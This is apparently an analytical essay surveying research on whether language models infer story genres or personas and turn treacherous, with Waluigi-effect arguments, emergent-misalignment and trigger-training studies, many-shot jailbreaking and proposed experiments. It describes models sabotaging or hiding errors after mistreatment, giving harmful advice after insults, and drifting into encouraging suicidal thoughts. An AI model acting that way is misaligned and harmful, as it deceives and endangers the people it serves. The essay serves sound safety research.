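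Most conversations should fall between these extremes. If every turn after the first multiplied the odds by 1.3 instead of 3, five turns would give an 8% probability of a thriller and a 2.5% probability of treachery. Turns can also be more informative together than separately. For example, praise, blame, a boast and a date for the Assistant's replacement could each occur in an ordinary job, but in that order they resemble the plot of a story.

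By the same formula, post-training could prevent treachery in two ways. It could lower the starting probability of a thriller. If that fell from 1% to 0.01%, five independent turns would raise it to only 2.4%, but nine would raise it to 66%. Or it could make the Assistant less likely to be treacherous within a thriller. If that probability fell from 30% to 0.2%, the Assistant would give a treacherous reply only 0.17% of the time when the probability of a thriller was 71%.

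### The Waluigi argument

Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023) applied similar reasoning to chatbots. The name comes from Nintendo's Mario games, in which Luigi is a hero and Waluigi is his wicked counterpart. Nardo uses "luigi" for the well-behaved character that developers want and "waluigi" for a character with the opposite traits, who may be posing as the luigi.

In Nardo's main example, Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants and loves bacon and eggs, and Bob agrees with patriotic enthusiasm. If this were the first page of a novel, a reader might expect a dystopia with breakfast police, in which Bob secretly likes croissants and eventually starts the uprising. It could also be an advertisement or a romantic comedy in which Bob means what he says. A model predicting Bob's next line has to allow for both possibilities, so its prediction is a mixture of what a sincere Bob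 and a pretending Bob would say.

Nardo gives three reasons to expect waluigis:

- Rules tend to appear where people break them. A forum rule against discussing pink elephants suggests that somebody will discuss them.
- Once a text has specified a character in detail, specifying its opposite takes little more.
- Stories with a hero usually have an antagonist with the hero's traits reversed. *101 Dalmatians* introduces a kind couple who love dogs, and then Cruella de Vil.

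Nardo calls these the same explanation in three forms, but they support different conclusions. Cruella is a separate character from the kind couple, who never turn into her. The antagonist pattern therefore predicts that a villain will appear, and in the shopkeeper's conversation the shopkeeper already fills that role. The trope "Evil All Along", in which a seemingly good character turns out to have been a villain from the start, fits better. *Waluigi Effect* (2023), a short reference page on the forum LessWrong, names this trope as one of several causes.

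### Do conversations tend to end with the villain?

Nardo also conjectured that longer conversations are more likely to end up with a waluigi. A waluigi can imitate a luigi, so a polite reply never rules one out, but a sincere Bob would not write even one line in praise of croissants. As evidence, Nardo cited published conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned rude and never became friendly again.

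Commenters pointed out that the post was mistaken, because polite replies are evidence against any waluigi that would sometimes have been rude, even though they can't rule out every waluigi. In one commenter's example, a luigi always outputs A, a waluigi outputs A or B with equal probability, and both characters are equally likely at the start. After ten A's, the probability of a waluigi has fallen to 1 in 1,025. Across all conversations, the chance that a B appears approaches 50% as they get longer but never exceeds it, because the character is a luigi in half of them.

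The same reasoning applies to any number of genres. Suppose a model writes the whole conversation by sampling from its own mixture. Let x be a possible next turn and "prior" the genre's probability before that turn. Then the genre's expected probability afterwards is:

```
sum over x of  p(x) × [ prior × p(x | genre) / p(x) ]
      = prior × sum over x of p(x | genre)
      = prior
```

In the commenter's example, the waluigi starts with a probability of 0.5. The first output is A with a probability of 0.75, which lowers the waluigi's probability to 1/3, or B with a probability of 0.25, which raises it to 1. The average is 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5, the same as at the start. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. If a thriller starts with a probability of 1%, its average probability stays at 1% after any number of turns, and its probability can reach 50% in at most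 2% of such conversations.

A martingale can still produce the pattern Nardo saw in Bing. The waluigi's probability drifts down in most conversations and jumps up in a few, and after a jump it stays high. Anyone who looks only at the conversations with a jump will see sudden turns to rudeness and no recoveries. People are also more likely to publish conversations that go wrong.

The shift in the five-turn example is still possible, because the shopkeeper writes half of that conversation. His messages needn't follow the model's predictions, so a user who keeps adding thriller elements can steadily raise the probability the model assigns to a thriller. On this theory, length alone doesn't make a conversation dangerous.

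A one-way drift needs a further assumption, and another commenter suggested limited memory. Suppose the model can use only the last ten outputs, and a waluigi that has produced one B produces only B afterwards. The waluigi's probability then never falls below 1 in 1,025, so the next output always has at least a 1 in 2,050 chance of being B. After about 1,400 more outputs, there is an even chance that a B has appeared, and once one does, every later output is also B.

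Nardo accepted that the critics were probably right about the maths and agreed that limited memory favours waluigis, but no longer called the change inevitable, since a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word for ever. The memory argument doesn't apply to the shopkeeper, whose fifty messages fit easily into a current model's input. The argument also holds only if the waluigi never reforms, and some fictional villains, such as Scrooge, do.

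Real models could drift for other reasons. The results of Falck and colleagues suggest that models don't sample from an exact Bayesian mixture, but the drift they found was in artificial data and didn't involve villains. Drift could equally favour the luigi. In the commenter's example, software that always chose the most probable output would choose A every time, and the waluigi's probability would shrink towards zero.

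### Opposites without a story

Nardo's point about opposites doesn't depend on plots. A description of a character consists of traits, such as politeness or honesty, and a value for each. Nearly all the information is in the choice of traits. Suppose it takes 20 bits to pick out each of ten traits and one bit to say whether the character has it or its reverse. The full description takes 210 bits, and describing the opposite character might then take only a few more. So a developer who trains a model to produce a polite and honest character has also supplied most of the information needed to specify a rude and dishonest one.

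A character can have a short description, such as "the same, but left-handed", without being probable. An openly rude character is easy to describe but fits poorly in a polite conversation. The argument explains why a small push might reverse a character, but not where the push comes from. Nardo adds that the relevant measure is probably how likely each character is under the model, not how long its description is. That makes the claim harder to settle by argument, because it depends on how often such reversals occur in the training text.

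Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, derive a Waluigi effect from mathematics that doesn't involve stories. They treat a model as a combination of smaller agents, each with its own probabilities for what comes next. The genre formula averages probabilities, but they multiply them, which corresponds to adding scores in the last layer of a neural network:

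```
P(outcome) is proportional to  P1(outcome)^β1 × P2(outcome)^β2 × ...
```

Each β is an agent's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The paper proves that eliciting a benevolent persona induces an antagonistic one. A simple case shows how this could happen. With two agents of equal weight, the model's odds are the square root of the product of the agents' odds. Suppose the model favours helping over harming by 9 to 1. If one agent favours helping by 810 to 1, the other must favour harming by 10 to 1, because the square root of 810 × 0.1 is 9.

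In this simple case, however, the model still favours helping by 9 to 1. The antagonist is part of a mathematical decomposition, and its existence doesn't mean that the Assistant will ever speak in that role. Lee and colleagues also prove that, to a first approximation, bringing out the antagonist and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more than only reinforcing the benevolent persona. This result is about training and doesn't predict what happens in an ordinary conversation.

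### Inferring a character

The persona selection model, proposed by Marks and colleagues, applies Bayesian inference to characters. In this theory, pre-training gives a model a probability distribution over personas. Each post-training example is then evidence about the Assistant, raising the probability of personas that would have given the example's reply and lowering the probability of those that wouldn't. The result is still a distribution, so a conversation's text can narrow it further. The theory doesn't require the Assistant to be a single consistent character, or the model to stay in character all the time.

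*R$^2$A* (2026) expresses the idea with the same kind of formula as Xie and colleagues, but replaces the concept with a hidden persona. It separates the selection of a persona from its realisation, which is how the model acts after selecting it. A model might select the persona of an honest bookkeeper and still get the sums wrong, and a shopkeeper could mistake the errors for sabotage.

This theory also helps to assess another of Nardo's claims, that training on human ratings can't remove a waluigi who behaves well when watched, and may even favour it. If the waluigi and the luigi give identical replies in training, no example changes the odds between them. Training then can't remove the waluigi, as Nardo says, but it doesn't favour it either. If the odds were 1 to 99 before, they are still 1 to 99 after a million examples. Nobody worries about a character who is helpful until it begins to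 rant about toaster ovens, though, as one commenter observed, it would get good ratings too.

Marks and colleagues discuss two ways the shopkeeper's Assistant could turn against him. First, a model might be simulating a whole story around the Assistant, with a plot like that of *Breaking Bad*, in which a genuinely helpful character becomes corrupt. The corruption would come from the story or its implied author, without the Assistant planning it. Second, because people resent mistreatment, a model might give a mistreated Assistant a resentful character, perhaps resentful enough to sabotage its developer. The researchers present both as possibilities and report no case of either.

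Post-training may also change which plots a model expects. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that offered it one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant a dice problem, which the model tends to prefer, and tails meant a harmful task. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In variants of this test, the base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

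There is no obvious reason why a pure text predictor would predict that the coin favours the Assistant, so this is evidence against the strictest version of the theory. One explanation Marks and colleagues consider is that post-training teaches a model to predict situations that turn out well for the Assistant. If so, post-training could make revenge less probable by changing the story the model predicts, even if the model's representation of the Assistant stays the same.

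It is also uncertain whether a change in behaviour always comes from selecting a different persona. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports selection, since internal directions for traits form early in pre-training and still steer the model after post-training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training can also damage a model's ability to keep personas apart. If so, a hostile reply might come from a model that is mixing up personas rather than playing a villain.

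### How the predictions differ

Several of these explanations could account for a treacherous reply to the shopkeeper. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change one feature of the conversation at a time and see whether treacherous replies became more or less common.

| Change to the conversation | If the model infers a genre | If it infers a resentful character | If opposites are easy to reach |
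|---|---|---|---|
| Add a storm, a locked ledger and a countdown, but make the shopkeeper kind | More treachery | Little change | Little change |
| Keep the cruelty, but write it as routine office email | Less treachery | Little change | Little change |
| Make the shopkeeper kind, and describe the Assistant's loyalty at length | Little change, unless it reads as foreshadowing | Little change | More treachery |

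The first and third rows compare the new version with an ordinary friendly conversation, and the second compares it with the original. The predictions aren't fully separate, since cruelty is a sign of a thriller, and the same insult may seem less cruel in an office email. A researcher could ask readers to rate how cruel each version is, then compare only versions with similar ratings.

Neutral traits allow a cleaner test of the claim about opposites. If the claim is right and the shopkeeper insists that the Assistant give every weight in kilograms, an unprompted switch to pounds should become more likely. Explanations based on genre or resentment don't predict that switch. If the model has instead lost the ability to keep personas apart, its replies should become inconsistent in general rather than consistently opposite to what was asked.

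Genre inference also predicts that the shopkeeper will change, because a genre governs every character in a story. To test this, the researcher could have the model write the shopkeeper's next message in the friendly conversation with the storm and the countdown. If the model has inferred a thriller, he should become more sinister too, perhaps asking who else has seen the ledger. If only the Assistant changes, an explanation based on its character is more likely.

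## Experiments on whether stories change how a model behaves

No published experiment seems to have varied the plot of an ordinary conversation and counted the treacherous replies, though the search was short and could have missed one. The trope account combines three claims: text can bring out a type of character in a model, a story can change what the model does, and the plot determines when the change comes. There is good evidence for the first claim and some for the second, but hardly anyone has tested the third.

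### Measuring distance from the Assistant

To map the characters a model can play, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. They averaged the hidden states for each role and then computed a direction:

```
Assistant Axis = average hidden state as the Assistant
               − average hidden state in the other roles
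```

Reviewers and consultants are near the Assistant end of this axis, and ghosts and bards near the other. Steering a model away from the Assistant end made it more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen 3 32B was told to act as a debugger, it still called itself Qwen. After steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play users who held long conversations with the three models without asking them to role-play. The three models stayed near the Assistant end while they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

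Distance from the Assistant correlated moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52), but it doesn't identify which character the model is playing. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers. So a model's persona can shift in an ordinary conversation without the model becoming a villain.

The shopkeeper mostly sends small, well-defined tasks, and such messages kept the models near the Assistant end. His earlier cruelty may also matter less than his latest request, because the content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. This seems to count against the trope account, since a revenge plot builds up over many messages. But Lu and colleagues didn't hold the latest message fixed while changing the ones before it, so their result doesn't show that the earlier messages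 had no effect.

They also tested a way to keep a model in character. Whenever a hidden state falls below a minimum position on the axis, they push it back up:

```
new hidden state = h + v × max(minimum − position of h, 0)
```

Here h is the hidden state and v is the direction of the axis, with length 1. If the position is 2 and the minimum is 5, the formula adds 3. With the best settings, this cut harmful replies to role-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of general ability. Leaving the Assistant persona therefore seems to cause some of the harmful replies, at least when a user is trying to elicit them.

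### Where the villains come from

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) links it to a "toxic persona" feature, the one that most effectively steered the original model towards misalignment. The pre-training documents that activated this feature most strongly were quotes from morally questionable characters. Like the paperclip goal that Claude Opus 4 supplied for itself, this suggests that the villains a model plays come partly from its training text.

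In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such features in four open models. Steering a single feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful training. They then searched a million web pages for the text that most strongly activated 23 of these features, and found descriptions of fictional villains, often on fan sites, but also accounts of abuse and sarcastic blog posts about politics. Fiction is therefore only one of several likely sources.

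Text about villains did little on its own to corrupt the Assistant. Vetter and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini clean up 1,000 such pages, then trained Gemma 3 27B on them as replies to made-up requests. At the higher of two learning rates, the model gave misaligned answers 4.6% of the time and incoherent ones 32% of the time. When the training data was instead new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote using the pages as inspiration, 10.4% of the model's answers were misaligned and 9.6% were incoherent. Questions and answers inspired by random pages led to only 4.0% misaligned answers, so the villainous content did contribute.

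It isn't clear whether the second method worked because of the structure of the replies or because a model had written them. Either explanation weakens the link between ordinary fiction and the Assistant, because novels don't look like replies, and people wrote most of the novels in the training data. But a thousand pages at the end of training is a poor imitation of the vast amount of fiction in pre-training.

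A model can also learn to play a bad character in response to a cue. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, trained models on 500 malicious replies to requests that began with a trigger phrase, and 500 normal replies to the same requests without it. The models then played the malicious character when the phrase was present and mostly did not otherwise. But the researchers had trained the models to respond to that cue, whereas the trope account requires a plot to work as a cue without such training.

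Su and colleagues also report that training on an evil character caused far more misalignment than training on incorrect advice. This comparison is less informative because the evil character's training replies already contained the malice that the test measured.

What an act implies about a character also affects how the model behaves. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which training on insecure code no longer caused broad misalignment once the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was essentially the same, but writing it was now a sign of obedience instead of malice.

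### Playing a villain badly

Models play villains poorly, even when asked to. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports that the less moral a character is, the less faithfully models portray it. Faithfulness dropped most at the step to self-serving characters, and deceit and manipulation were among the hardest traits to portray. The shopkeeper's Assistant would need both traits to hide an error behind polite replies.

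This makes a convincing revenge less likely, but a model that plays a villain clumsily can still ruin the accounts. The models were also told to act, so the results don't show how often a model would turn villainous without being asked.

Emergent misalignment may not be villain role-play. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* gave a questionnaire about moral values to models trained on insecure code and to ordinary models playing eight toxic characters, including a vengeful prison guard. The characters gave low scores to care and fairness, but none matched the answers of the models trained on insecure code. Eight characters are too few to rule out a match with some other villain, but the result is a reason not to treat every harmful reply as evidence that a model has adopted a character from a story.

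A model can also play a character without changing much of what it represents as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play fifteen characters from the past, including Darwin in 1882. It tested false claims each character would have believed, such as that light travels through the aether. A probe scored each claim on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one.

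| Training | Rise in the probe's score | Stood by the claim when challenged | Used the claim in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful training that caused emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because the researchers tested that model on different claims, including denials of historical atrocities. They also accept that the probe may measure something close to truth rather than truth itself, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

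A prompt alone made the model identify as the character every time, but changed little about what it represented as true. A persona shift caused by a conversation would probably be shallow too, since a conversation doesn't alter the model's weights. It could still do damage, because a model playing a vengeful steward might represent the correct total internally and write down a different one.

### A bedtime story before a game

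The evidence so far concerns characters. To see whether a story can change conduct, Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Stories*, had copies of Llama 3.1 70B play a public goods game. In each of five rounds, four players receive 10 tokens each and decide how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally:

```
payoff = 10 − own contribution + 1.5 × (total contributions) / 4
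```

If everyone contributes everything, each player gets 15 tokens. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. But if three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the three get 11.25 each and the fourth gets 21.25.

Before the game, each player received the line "Your behavior is influenced by the following bedtime story", followed by a summary of a story. Eight of the stories were about cooperation. The four controls were no instruction, an instruction to maximise one's own reward, and two nonsense stories. When all four players had the same story, some of the cooperation stories led to clearly larger contributions than the nonsense stories or the selfish instruction did. The ranking of the stories stayed about the same in groups of 16 and 32.

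When the players had different stories, those with the selfish instruction earned the most, and some players with cooperation stories earned much less. This ranking follows from the rules of the game. Each token a player contributes returns only 0.375 tokens to that player, so whoever contributes least earns the most in any mixed group. The ranking would be the same if every player behaved exactly as before, so what Großmann and colleagues call a reversal doesn't show that the stories had stopped encouraging cooperation.

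The experiment shows that a story in the prompt can change a model's decisions, but not that the plot caused the change. The cooperation stories contain many words about teamwork, as Großmann and colleagues point out, and the nonsense stories don't control for that. The introductory sentence is also close to an instruction to follow the story's example. Useful further controls would be the same story with its sentences shuffled, and a story with just as much teamwork in which the people who cooperate lose everything.

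Even with those controls, the players would be reading a story about other people and then playing a game, whereas the shopkeeper's Assistant would have to treat its own conversation as the story.

### Text about good and bad AI

Stories could also affect a model during training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed mainly in their training text about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the training text was extra documents in which AI systems faced difficult choices and behaved either well or badly. The researchers then asked the models to choose between two actions, such as making a successor loyal to its developers or to the model's own values. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad action.

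| Training text | Questions covered by the extra documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45% to 9% is large, and it extended to questions that no extra document covered. The evidence that bad examples cause harm is weaker. Random guessing would give 50%, and so would always choosing the first answer, because the researchers tested the answers in both orders. The model with extra bad examples may therefore have been close to guessing. It also did no worse than the ordinary model on the other questions.

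Post-training reduced the benefit of the good examples but didn't remove it. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34% of the time and the model with good examples 9% of the time, a gap of 25 percentage points, down from 36. The model with extra bad examples ended up slightly better than the ordinary one, though bad examples added only late in training had a more lasting effect.

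The extra documents didn't need a plot to have this effect. They included science fiction and film summaries, but also research papers, news articles and textbook chapters, and Tice and colleagues didn't measure the effect of each kind. They also tested two sets of fiction separately. One was 5,219 older books rewritten to include a good AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The other was 28,872 new stories about a virtuous being whose only name was a special marker. Both worked much less well than the documents about difficult choices.

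The fiction and the other documents differed in content as well as form, so that result doesn't show that narrative form is ineffective. The fiction mostly described everyday good behaviour, while the other documents described the same kinds of choices as the test. Much of the fiction was also about scenery and other characters. A fair comparison would present the same AI making the same decision for the same reasons, once as a story and once as a report.

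### Helpers who turn on rude people

*Story Imprinting* (2026) is the closest match to the shopkeeper's conversation, although its training stories contain no AI. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another with an everyday problem, such as planning a trip. In some, the person being helped suddenly insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice.

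Another model then played users who asked the trained models for advice on new problems. The users either stayed polite or insulted the trained models halfway through the conversation. The table shows how often the trained models gave harmful advice.

| Stories used in training | Polite user | Rude user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.3% |
| 6,000 without sabotage | 0% | 0.9% |
| 5,900 without sabotage, 100 with it | 0% | 16% |

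In one conversation about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, a trained model gave careful advice, then, after an insult, recommended bypassing the breaker. So a hundred stories about people were enough to teach a model a sequence of events that it could apply to its own turns as the Assistant. This ability is the fourth requirement of the trope account.

However, the first row of the table is evidence against the account. GPT-4.1's ordinary training data must have included many stories about mistreated helpers who take revenge, yet without the extra stories it gave harmful advice to only about two of 720 rude users. One outburst in a short conversation evidently isn't enough to make GPT-4.1 likely to give harmful advice. Fifty cruel messages might be, but this experiment didn't test that.

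The kind of character also matters. In another experiment, the researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on two sets of stories. When told not to do something, helpful characters in one set started talking about bees, and dismissive characters in the other started talking about crows. The researchers also swapped the bees and crows, in case one habit was easier to learn. The Assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When a prompt told the model to be dismissive, the pattern reversed.

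Resemblance can depend on minor details. When two sets of helpers differed only in the university named on their mugs and sweatshirts, GPT-4.1 adopted habits from helpers whose items named elite universities 50% of the time and from the others 22% of the time.

This suggests that a loyal steward who turns on his master would influence the Assistant more than an openly evil machine would, because the steward starts out more like the Assistant. But fictional helpers who stay loyal would also have more influence for the same reason, and they may well be more common.

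Models can also pick up traits that the stories only imply. In one set of stories, the helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets, but their body language suggested they disliked the work. Kimi K2.6 normally chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 36% of the time. After training on these stories, it did so 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories.

These stories had a much clearer effect than Tice and colleagues' fiction, but the experiments differ in too many ways to say why. The models were probably far more capable, the stories came at the end of training, and the tests used the same triggers as the stories. A language model wrote all the stories, so the results don't show whether novels by people would have the same effect.

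The researchers note that their stories lack a clear plot. The insult directly triggers the sabotage, so a model could learn a simple rule about insults without learning anything about where a betrayal belongs in a story.

### Does the plot decide when the change comes?

Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026), in *The Storyteller in the Model*, argue that models absorb roles and arcs from human writing and drift towards them in long conversations. Their paper reviews other people's research and doesn't include a new experiment. Their most direct support for the effect of length is a study of "many-shot jailbreaking", in which a prompt contains many examples of a model giving forbidden answers. The more examples the prompt contains, the more likely the model is to give a forbidden answer itself.

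Many-shot jailbreaking shows that a long context can change behaviour, but its examples repeat one kind of exchange and have no plot. By the same logic, fifty polite replies should make the next reply more likely to be polite, whereas in a story of betrayal many loyal acts come before the first disloyal one. Rigby and colleagues also acknowledge that post-training changes a model so much that it is hard to attribute a drift to stories in the original training text.

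### A test of event order

To test whether the plot matters, a researcher could keep the facts and characters the same and change only the order of events. The shopkeeper's opening message would state the facts, including that he will replace the Assistant on Friday. The researcher would then write ten kind messages and ten cruel ones, each worded to make sense anywhere in the conversation, and arrange them in four ways.

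| Version | Arrangement | Story it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Betrayal | Kind messages first, cruel ones later | A loyal servant learns what his master is like |
| Reconciliation | Cruel messages first, kind ones later | A hard master softens |
| No arc | Kind and cruel messages mixed at random | An ordinary difficult boss |
| List | All twenty as quotations in one document, in alphabetical order | None |

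Every version would end with the same ten routine requests, so that the latest messages are identical. In the last request, the Assistant finds that it has entered an invoice twice and can either report the error or hide it. The researcher would also supply the Assistant's earlier replies to the twenty messages, because small differences in the model's own early replies could grow over the conversation. Each reply would stay with its message, and the list would quote the replies too.

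Before running the test, the researcher should check that the model predicts different plots for the different versions. They could present each version as a story about a human clerk and ask the model for a hundred predicted endings. If revenge is no more common after the betrayal version than after the reconciliation version, the model hasn't distinguished between them, and we can't learn from its behaviour as the Assistant whether it would act on the difference.

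If only the amount of cruelty matters, the Assistant should hide the error equally often in all four versions. If the most recent treatment matters, it should hide the error more often in the betrayal version than in the reconciliation version, but the gap should shrink as the researcher adds routine requests. A gap that remains and is widest for the scripts with the most predicted revenge would support the trope account.

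Comparing a boss who turns cruel with one who turns kind wouldn't show whether the plot affects the model's behavior, because a realistic person would also resent the cruel boss more. The researcher could separate plot from resentment by moving an event that matters only dramatically. For example, the shopkeeper could mention at the start that the shop's centenary dinner is on Wednesday, Thursday or Friday, with the day varying between runs and the rest of the conversation staying the same. In a novel, the bookkeeper would probably take revenge on the night of the dinner, but a real bookkeeper who resented the shopkeeper would have no particular reason to falsify the accounts that evening. If the treachery moved with the dinner, the plot would be affecting when the model's behavior changes.

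Treachery may be very rare, so the test would have to be large. If the normal rate is 0.3%, as it was for GPT-4.1 with rude users, the researcher would need about 2,000 conversations per version to reliably detect a rise to 1%. The conversations should also cover dozens of different workplaces, because any one script could have an odd effect of its own. With an open model, the researcher could instead write one reply that hides the error and one that reports it, and compare their probabilities with the same log ratio as in the test about the hero's money. If the ratio of hiding to reporting rose from 1/100,000 to 1/1,000, a few hundred sampled conversations would probably miss the change, but the log ratio would rise by 4.6.

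A training experiment could test whether a model can learn such a pattern from stories. Every story would contain a favour and a broken promise, and the helper would start talking about bees only when the broken promise came second. Neither event alone would predict the bees, so a model that mentioned them in the right conversations must have learned the order.

If the first test found an effect of plot, the researcher could repeat it using Lu and colleagues' method to hold the model near the Assistant end of the axis. If the treachery disappeared, it probably depended on a persona shift. If it continued, the model might be following the plot while still representing itself as the Assistant.
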